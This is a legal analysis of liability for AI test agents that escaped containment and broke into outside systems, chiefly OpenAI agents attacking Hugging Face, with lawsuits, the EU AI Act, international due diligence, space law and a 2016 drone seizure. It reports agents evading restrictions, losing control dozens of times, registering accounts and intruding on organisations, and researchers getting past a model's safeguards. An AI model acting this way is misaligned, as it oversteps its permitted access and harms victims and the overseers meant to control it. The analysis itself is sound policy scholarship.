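On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers knowingly accessing a computer, or causing one to be accessed, without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

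LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

This rules out the simplest version of the responsibility gap argument in California's civil courts. But a plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, including that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST may have trouble getting that far, because the right to sue under section 502 itself belongs to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and LASST owns neither.

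### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British prosecutors would face similar difficulties if agents like these broke into a computer in the UK. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure access to a program or data, and to know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3, which covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or risk doing so, looks more promising. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, and "doing an act" includes causing one to be done, as an engineer arguably does by starting an agent.

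The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that this would be enough. The person must still know that the act is unauthorised, and the firm reads the recklessness provision as covering the effects of a deliberate act against a computer. The provision would not seem to cover a person who didn't know that the act would happen.

HSF Kramer wrote its analysis on 23 July, when OpenAI appeared to have had no warning. OpenAI's August account weakens that part of the analysis. But the leaders of the July response could still say that nobody had told them about the message board, and a prosecutor would have to find a particular person who knew enough.

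Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the Act may have a gap, since it has no clear offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. An offence of reckless release would fit OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI staff had seen a warning. An offence of negligent release could cover both, but it would criminalise people who had only misunderstood a contractor.

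### Negligence

A negligence claim avoids most of these problems. The victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the loss. Nobody at the company needs to have intended the intrusion or known about it.

The companies' own reports contain much of the evidence. OpenAI says that early signals should have triggered a faster response. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. American courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to prove negligence by pointing to improvements made after an accident, so the lists of new safeguards may be less useful to a plaintiff than they look. Statements about what went wrong before the accident are more likely to be admissible.

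Hugging Face would have a stronger case on foreseeability than Anthropic's victims, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents evade their restrictions several weeks earlier. Anthropic had no comparable warning, as far as is known, but it was running agents whose task was to break into systems, and it relied on an unchecked assumption about the internet. That looks careless even if nobody could have predicted which company the agents would find. Anthropic might also share liability with Irregular, since each could have caught the mistake.

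The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Many courts don't let a victim recover purely financial losses in a negligence claim. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face's known costs are mostly for investigation and repair. The company would have to argue that the agents damaged its machines or data, or that the court should make an exception because OpenAI was already its customer.

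### The California Attorney General's case

States can sue without having suffered losses themselves. In August and September, officials mostly asked questions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, for example, announced a joint demand for answers by 15 states. California filed its suit on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public rights) and of misleading people about how safely it ran its tests. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of those incidents will matter, because only incidents that OpenAI knew about before July could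 have helped it foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces, which is a weak answer to a charge of carelessness. In 1932, for example, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most other tugs didn't carry them either. The claim that OpenAI misled the public is easier to prove in one respect, because it concerns what the company said about its safeguards rather than what its agents did.

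A separate suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Four advocacy groups filed it on 12 November, seeking court orders, not damages.

### Why an agent is not yet an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If this rule covered AI agents, Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove that an OpenAI engineer was careless. It could argue that the agents were doing the job OpenAI had given them, but in a way OpenAI had not authorised, like a delivery driver who speeds to finish a round.

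Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong committed by another. Since an AI agent is not a legal person, it can't commit the wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of the person who uses it. HSF Kramer describes applying vicarious liability to AI agents as untested.

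A court could extend vicarious liability by treating the agent as if it were an employee, without making it a legal person or holding it liable. English courts have already extended the doctrine to some relationships "akin to employment", although those involved humans.

The extension might not change much for these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are already vicariously liable if any of the engineers who set up the tests was negligent. The extension would matter most if everyone had taken reasonable care and an agent had still got out. The victim currently bears the loss in that case, which seems unfair because the company chose to run the test and the victim had no say in it. The objection is that judges would be creating strict liability for a whole industry by analogy, when a legislature could decide which activities are dangerous enough to justify it.

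### Product liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. They can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect if it refuses.

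None of this would have helped Hugging Face, because only human beings can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. It also exempts a manufacturer that never put the product on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research only.

The directive suits a different kind of accident. If a woman in Lyon buys an AI agent to organise her family photographs and it deletes them, she may have a claim. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative instead, so she may not have to go to court in California.

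### Promises made by software

Autonomy has caused less trouble in contract law, because courts are used to holding businesses to what their machines tell customers. Jake Moffatt, the passenger in the 2024 Air Canada case, had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for travel after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The tribunal refused to let the airline blame the chatbot, found the airline had negligently misled Moffatt, and ordered it to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

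The case is a modest precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided it, and it concerned a chatbot that the airline had put on its own website to answer customers' questions. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is not communicating with anyone on its operator's behalf.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which countries can copy into their own legislation. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes the action to the person who uses the system. The other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A seller therefore couldn't enforce an obviously absurd order from a company's automated purchasing agent,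 but could usually enforce one that was just a bad deal.

Attribution is harder for one of Anthropic's test agents, which registered an email account and an account on a software registry, and presumably accepted the terms of both. Anthropic was using the agent, which points towards attributing the registrations to Anthropic. But Anthropic was not using it to make contracts and thought the agent was cut off from the outside world. The registry had no way of knowing that, so it could probably hold Anthropic to the terms under the model law's approach to surprises.

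### Victims in other countries

OpenAI's agents also affected organisations outside the United States. Stanciuc reports that California's complaint lists a German website called DseWiki and says that agents took data from Australian government websites. Anthropic has not said where its three victims are.

The American hacking statute can protect computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications, so a foreign victim could sue in the United States, but it would face the same difficulty over intent. It could also sue at home. Under EU rules, a court usually applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, which for the German website would normally be German law. If the company had no assets in Germany, the victim would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

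A government can sue a foreign company, just as any other victim can. If Australia sued OpenAI, the company could not claim sovereign immunity because it is not a state. A government that suffers an intrusion may therefore find it easier to recover money from a private lab than from another government.

### The EU's AI Act

Regulators can act before a victim sues. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, wherever those companies are based. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that a US address "does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach".

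Under Article 55, these companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission says include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Fortune (2026). They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. HSF Kramer points out that whether an incident is "serious" depends on its consequences. The Act's definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of test data might not meet this definition, but an intrusion by the same agents into a hospital's network could have.

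The companies' best defence is probably the exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The Act's wording gives the companies some support, because it defines real-world testing as a temporary test outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data, and neither company planned one. But that reading would exempt a company that failed to contain its model and not one that tested its model openly on the internet, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

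The Commission might not have to win that argument. The exemption covers work done before a model's release, so it might not protect tests on a model already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and an investigator could ask whether it was on the European market at the time. People interviewed by Bloomberg said the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

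The inquiry has moved slowly. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that Commission officials were talking to both companies. The AI Office's enforcement powers began two days later. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Office had sent formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. A company can be fined for refusing a formal request or giving misleading answers, even if the incident itself turns out to be exempt.

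On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that officials had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales, but none of that money would go to the organisations the agents broke into.

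## What a state owes when a private AI agent causes harm abroad

Three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the American security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis."

He is probably right about the politics. The United States would have a weaker case in law, because a company's conduct is not attributable to China just because the company is Chinese. Unless Chinese officials had instructed or controlled the test, or later adopted the intrusion as their own, the ILC Articles would treat the intrusion as a private act, and the United States would have to complain about what China itself had failed to do.

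American companies can cause the same problem for other countries. If California's complaint is right that OpenAI's agents also reached websites in Germany and Australia, those countries could already ask whether the United States did enough to prevent it.

### The mines and the smelter

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not determine who had laid the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), it still held Albania responsible, because Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. The Court relied on every state's general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

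*Trail Smelter* is closer to the case of an AI company. A private smelter in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged farms and forests. No Canadian official ran the smelter, and the business was lawful. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

The Trail Smelter award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already agreed to arbitrate and to pay for the earlier damage, and the tribunal took much of its reasoning from cases between US states. It also limited the principle to injuries "of serious consequence" that the claimant could prove by clear and convincing evidence.

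In 2001, the International Law Commission adopted both the ILC Articles and a separate set of articles on preventing transboundary harm. The latter apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad. The state must authorise these activities in advance, assess their risks and notify the states they are likely to affect. The articles cover a risk of disastrous harm even if it is improbable, which suits frontier AI well. But they cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, so they could apply to an agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators but probably not to one that copied a dataset.

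### How much care is enough

The fullest recent account of due diligence is the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), which confirms that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private actors under its jurisdiction. The opinion is advisory and concerns the environment, so it settles nothing about AI. But the International Court of Justice traced the duty back to *Corfu Channel*, which had nothing to do with pollution, and most of its reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere:

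- Knowledge: the state must know of the risk or have reason to know. It can't protect itself by not looking, because the Court expects states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess the risk.
- Capacity: the Court expects more of a rich state with strong institutions. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on the information may not be at fault.
- Reasonable measures: the state needs laws, procedures and enforcement that cover private operators, and it must be vigilant in applying them. If readily available technology can deal with the risk, the Court expects the state to use it.
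- Seriousness of harm: the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm. The more probable and the more serious the harm, the more care the state must take.

A state that takes this much care is not in breach even if an agent escapes, because due diligence does not guarantee a result.

In Schneier's hypothetical, much would depend on the rules China had in place before the test. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and government filings for some public services, but they exempt development work not offered to the public in China. An internal test like OpenAI's would probably have been exempt. The United States could call this a gap in China's system. China could reply that the EU's AI Act also exempts much research before release, so it had done as much as other careful governments. The Court takes current international standards into account, including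 non-binding ones, but in July 2026 there was no clear standard for containing agents during tests.

### Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave online. One is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technology. In 2021, another group explained that a state should take reasonable and feasible steps to deal with such an act once it learns of it, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks.

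The wording fits a private company's agent poorly. An internationally wrongful act is normally the act of a state, so a literal reading leaves out the Chinese company. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that the UN norms focus on conduct attributable to states although private infrastructure companies will run most automated cyber defences.

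They also write that due diligence depends on identifiable human intent, which seems wrong. Albania lost the Corfu Channel case because it knew about the mines in its waters and failed to warn ships. The ICJ never determined who had laid the mines, let alone what they intended.

The Tallinn Manual, the expert guide to cyber operations, treats due diligence as binding law. Its rule covers operations from a state's territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences, even if private people carry them out. The Manual requires a state to act when it knows, or should know, about a particular operation, but rejects a general duty to take preventive measures.

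That version of the duty would do little about a fast agent. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, the intrusion into Hugging Face ended three days before the company announced it. If American officials had called Beijing on the day of the announcement, the attack would already have been over. China might have owed an investigation and some assurance that the company would not restart the test. A victim would get much more from a duty to prevent, like the one in the Commission's 2001 articles.

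Governments disagree about whether any binding duty exists in this area. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and the African Union accept one. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand doubt that a specific rule for cyberspace exists, and the United States has avoided endorsing one. The United Kingdom argues that states would hardly have called the UN norm non-binding if they thought the law already required the same thing. Those who accept a duty reply that *Corfu Channel* stated a general one and that states never made an exception for computers.

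The British argument works better against a special cyber rule than against the general one. But the doubters also worry that a binding duty could let a victim state take countermeasures against a state whose only fault was slow policing, and could give governments an excuse to watch their networks more closely. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is suitably cautious in saying that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care over AI agents. The article would apply that duty, if it exists, to malfunctions as well as misuse.

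To use the duty against China, the United States would have to accept it for OpenAI as well.

### What governments know now

Just Security also warned that states usually answer for foreseeable harms, but an AI agent's actions may be unpredictable. That objection has weakened since July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of test agents that broke into other organisations' systems. A government with a large AI industry can no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know such break-ins could happen.

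A government that knows agents sometimes escape still knows much less than Albania knew about one minefield. It may not know that a particular company is about to start a test with its monitoring switched off. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had told the FBI about the breach before OpenAI noticed that its own agents were involved. The US government could therefore have known about the attack for some days without knowing who was behind it. Under the Tallinn Manual's approach, that knowledge might not have obliged it to act against OpenAI.

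The climate opinion points towards a stricter answer, because the standard of care can rise as knowledge improves. On that reasoning, the published incidents should be enough to require governments to start regulating such tests, even if they can't predict which test will go wrong.

Some governments will know more than that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises US officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials who have tested a model can't easily plead ignorance about it later, so a cautious government lawyer might prefer that they not test it. But the Court expects states to look for information, which removes much of the advantage of staying ignorant.

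### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States had shown in June that it could cut off access to an AI model within days. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either version without a licence. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

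The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that other public models could do the same. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official disagreed and blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns.

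The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 in total according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

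*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak 2026) cites the directive as proof that "unilateral state authority" can abruptly change who may use a model. If another state complains that Americans released a dangerous model to the public, the directive is strong evidence that the United States had the capacity to restrict it. It is weaker evidence of capacity to control a company's internal tests, because it restricted access to two released models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the main model was for internal research. Germany would have to show that the United States could also have required OpenAI to isolate its test machines and monitor its agents.

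Objecting that the directive stretched its legal powers would not help the United States much internationally, since due diligence includes passing adequate laws, and a state can't use gaps in its own statutes as an excuse. Domestically, the objection has some support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that three of its advisory opinions pointed against treating remote access to software as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

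A state may be able to act and still lack the "national system" of legislation, procedures and enforcement that the ICJ expects. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile and increasingly ad hoc. Officials imposed a ban on a Friday evening and dropped it before the end of the month, which does not seem to meet the ICJ's standard.

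Luo (2026) proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations partly by regulating cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, keep records and sometimes cut off access. Providers' duties would be heavier where the potential harm is worse and they have more control. The United States already regulates such providers for other purposes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Luo's approach might cover a small lab that rents its machines, but a company that runs its own would need direct regulation.

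China's capacity depends on acting before a company publishes a model. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and no government can recall a model from computers abroad. In a July interview in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Stanford researcher Graham Webster thought Beijing could decide to restrict such releases if one showed a dangerous enough capability. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with an exemption for technology that is already public. None of this would matter much for a test inside a Chinese company's own data centre, because the authorities could easily reach the company and its machines.

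### What China would have to pay

The United States might lose even if it proved that China had been careless, because the known damage at Hugging Face was limited and may be too small to count as significant harm.

Even if the harm had been worse, compensation would be difficult to obtain. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done what the law required. The United States would likewise have to show that proper Chinese regulation would have stopped the agent. OpenAI's admission that its current monitoring software would have raised an alarm in time is the kind of evidence the United States would need.

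Without that evidence, the United States could expect a declaration that China was at fault and a demand that China fix its rules. Neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so diplomats would probably have to negotiate even those remedies.

### Space law as a stricter model

The rules would be very different if the Chinese company had launched a satellite. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and must authorise and continually supervise what those companies do there. The article was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

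The 1972 Liability Convention adds a duty for the launching state to pay compensation if a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if the state took every precaution. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays for the launch, or has its territory or facility used for it. For damage in space, the claimant has to prove fault. A victim's government can bring the claim without first going through the launching state's courts.

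Canada made the only formal claim under the Convention, after *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over its northern territory in January 1978. The search for radioactive debris cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Because the satellite belonged to the Soviet state, the case doesn't show how the Convention would work in practice when a private company causes the damage.

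Under a similar treaty for AI agents, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a foreign lab. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation, especially for harm that crosses borders. The treaty would also give governments a financial reason to supervise their AI companies, and they could pass the cost on to those companies. American law, for example, requires launch companies to carry insurance for claims by third parties, and the government may cover part of what the insurance doesn't.

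AI agents are more numerous than space objects and harder to trace to particular states. Launches are fairly rare and hard to hide, and the launching state normally registers what it puts into orbit. An AI agent might use a model that was trained in California, modified by a French company and run by a customer in Brazil on servers in Ireland. The Liability Convention makes all the launching states of an object jointly liable. If a treaty treated all four countries that way, the United States might have to pay for harm that anyone in the world caused with an American model. Countries with large AI industries are unlikely to sign such a treaty. The Convention also covers only death, injury and damage to property, so a treaty that copied its definition might not cover stolen data.

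Another option is to make the company strictly liable and leave the state to ensure that victims get paid. The International Law Commission recommended roughly this approach for hazardous activities in 2006, with compulsory insurance where appropriate. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* borrows a category from American law, under which people who carry out exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting, must pay for the damage they cause even without proof that they were careless. Making the company strictly liable would be easier for governments to accept, but a victim could receive too little if the company went bankrupt and its insurance was too small.

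The space model fits dangerous tests much better than it fits AI agents in general. Only a few companies can test the hacking abilities of the most advanced models with the safeguards off, and a government could license each series of tests, much as it licenses space launches. If an agent escaped, the state that licensed the test would pay, and it could recover the money from the company. In Schneier's hypothetical, China would have to pay Hugging Face's repair costs if the treaty counted them as damage, and nobody would need to prove what the Chinese government had known.

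## China's seizure of a US underwater drone in 2016

On 15 December 2016, USNS *Bowditch*, an unarmed American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship sent out a small boat, whose crew took one of them. Cronk (2016), in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, reports that the Americans repeatedly radioed demands for its return. The Chinese crew ignored them, said "We are returning to normal operations" and sailed away.

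The glider was about three metres long and measured the sea's temperature, salinity and speed of sound. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), it had just completed a pre-programmed survey route, so it was much simpler than an AI agent. But a craft that chose its own route would raise the same questions, because immunity depends mainly on who owns a craft and what it is for.

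Both the glider and its seizure were easy to attribute. The US Navy acknowledged the glider as its own, and a Chinese navy crew took it in full view of the Americans. Lawfare's *Water Wars* reports that the Pentagon was still trying to find out whether the crew or senior officials in Beijing had made the decision. The answer doesn't affect state responsibility, because a navy is a state organ. The two governments disagreed about whether China had any right to take the glider.

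### What each government said

The United States called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and the seizure unlawful. According to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016), China's defence ministry said that a navy lifeboat had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships. The ministry said China had decided to hand the device over after establishing that it was American. China returned it five days after the seizure, near the same spot.

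*Trump's drone tweet 'inaccurate'* (Zhang, 2016) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, who compared the glider to something found on the street, which the finder has to examine before checking the claimant and giving it back. The comparison doesn't fit the facts very well, since the claimant was within a few hundred yards and asking for the glider, which the Pentagon said was clearly marked. China's account might explain why its sailors picked the glider up, but it doesn't explain why they left with it.

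The Chinese researcher He Weibao, whom Zhang also quotes, argued that a navy may retrieve unidentified objects that could endanger shipping, even in international waters. This argument would be stronger if the glider had been drifting alone in a shipping lane.

### Whose waters they were

The glider was in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone (EEZ). An EEZ can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources there, but other states keep most of the freedoms they have on the high seas, including navigation.

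China claims much of the South China Sea inside a "nine-dash line" on its maps. *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that the seizure took place outside that line and that nothing the Chinese government said about the seizure suggested a claim to jurisdiction over the area. The defence ministry complained in general terms of American surveys "within Chinese waters", but it gave the location where it found the glider only as the South China Sea.

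China might have tried to claim its own EEZ around Scarborough Shoal, which is less than 200 nautical miles from where it seized the drone. The legal scholar Julian Ku called this a very weak claim, because an arbitration tribunal had recently ruled that the shoal is a rock with a territorial sea of only 12 nautical miles.

China has also long held that foreign militaries need the coastal state's permission to survey its EEZ, but the United States denies this. Even if China is right, the coastal state here was the Philippines, and China had no authority to enforce Philippine rights.

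### The American argument

Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, gave the fullest defence of the American position on the day after the seizure. Their argument on immunity relies on the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), and runs roughly as follows:

1. The glider is a vessel, which in the law of the sea generally means the same as a ship.
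2. The United States used it only for government, non-commercial work.
3. A government's ship in such service is immune from the jurisdiction of every other state.
4. China therefore had no right to seize it.

The United States, unlike China, is not a party to UNCLOS, but it accepts the convention's rules on navigation and immunity as customary law.

The premise about government service is the easiest to defend. AP's *China says it seized US Navy drone to ensure safety of ships* (2016) reports the Pentagon's statement that civilian contractors were operating the glider. This makes little difference, because Article 96 of UNCLOS covers ships that a state owns or operates, and contractors working for a navy are still doing government work. Some Chinese commentators suspected that the glider was really gathering military intelligence, but that would not be commercial work either.

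### Is a glider a ship?

UNCLOS uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably without defining either, so Kraska and Pedrozo borrow definitions from other treaties. A treaty on dumping waste at sea covers "waterborne or airborne craft of any type whatsoever", and the international collision regulations cover every kind of watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". Kraska and Pedrozo conclude that these definitions include even expendable instruments.

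Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, are more cautious because each treaty defines its terms for its own purposes. It makes sense for a treaty against dumping to cover anything that could dump waste, but this doesn't show that everything it covers has a ship's rights of navigation. The collision regulations may weaken the case for treating the glider as a ship, since it carries only its own instruments. Schmitt and Goddard doubt that those regulations apply to underwater vehicles at all.

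They also look at Article 94 of UNCLOS, which requires a state to ensure that every ship flying its flag has a qualified master and officers and a suitable crew. This suggests that the drafters had crewed ships in mind. An American lawyer could reply that the crew need only be appropriate "in qualification and numbers" for the type of ship, and that a glider needs no crew. The requirement for a master is harder to answer, unless the master can be in charge without being on board.

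Schmitt and Goddard don't rule out the broader reading. Some uncrewed craft are as large and capable as ordinary ships, and it would make sense for a treaty meant to regulate the whole sea to cover them. In 2017 they thought it was too early for a definite conclusion, and expected the way states treat such craft to settle the matter.

Later writers have not settled whether an underwater drone is a ship. Puspitawati, Susanto and colleagues (2026), in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles and the Normative Gaps of UNCLOS 1982*, find that the answer depends on the treaty. UNCLOS itself is unclear. Article 20 requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" to surface and show their flag in another state's territorial sea. It appears among the rules on ships' passage, which suggests that an underwater vehicle can be a ship. But Article 19 separately mentions launching a "military device", which seems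 closer to what the *Bowditch* did with its gliders.

Puspitawati and colleagues also argue that an underwater drone doesn't qualify as a ship under a 1986 convention on ship registration. This is weak evidence, because the convention, which is not in force, covers only vessels of at least 500 tons that carry goods or passengers in international trade, and so excludes fishing boats too.

A government could try to solve the problem by declaring its gliders to be ships. According to The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023), the law is moving towards letting each state decide, since each state already chooses which vessels to register. But if the state's decision were the only test, a government could make a buoy a ship by registering it, and other states would have to give it rights of passage through their waters. That prospect might restrain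 the United States, because it would have to accept for China's gliders whatever it claimed for its own.

Calling the glider a ship is therefore arguable, but it is the weakest part of the American case.

### Immunity without a ship

The glider might still be immune as part of the *Bowditch*. The German navy's legal manual treats an uncrewed craft as immune to the extent that an immune ship controls it, and Schmitt and Goddard think at least this much is clear. This rule suits a device on a cable better than a pre-programmed glider, which nobody may be controlling for most of its journey. China took this glider while the *Bowditch* was recovering it, which helps the United States' case, but the theory would give little basis for immunity if a glider were launched from a beach or were hundreds of miles from its ship.

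Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity* explains that, under American policy, an underwater drone can derive immunity from the ship or aircraft that launches it and may also count as a naval auxiliary, a support vessel that a navy owns or controls. The auxiliary label avoids the difficulty of calling a glider with no crew a warship. But an auxiliary is normally a vessel, so the argument still depends on whether the glider is one.

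The most promising alternative argument is that the glider was immune simply because it was state property. The US Navy's 2007 legal handbook called such devices "sovereign immune craft", regardless of what platform launched them. Schmitt and Goddard think the word "craft" points to the general immunity of state property, which they call "well-established, if poorly understood". UNCLOS leaves room for this immunity because many of its provisions are subject to other rules of international law. They conclude that the American position appears sound as long as the device belongs to the state and does only non-commercial work. They are much less sure than Kraska and Pedrozo that the glider was a ship, but they reach nearly the same result on immunity.

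The Strategist describes the immunity of an uncrewed craft that isn't a ship as "not entirely settled". The 2004 UN convention on state immunity mostly concerns court proceedings and the measures courts order against property, not a navy's seizure of an object at sea.

The seizure would have been hard to justify even if the glider had no immunity. Immunity is a defence against another state's jurisdiction, and China had no evident jurisdiction over an American device in the Philippine EEZ. Kraska and Pedrozo argue separately that China failed to show "due regard" for other states' freedom to use those waters. This argument is probably safer than the one from immunity because it doesn't depend on the glider being a ship. Launching and recovering the glider was part of the *Bowditch*'s lawful activity there.

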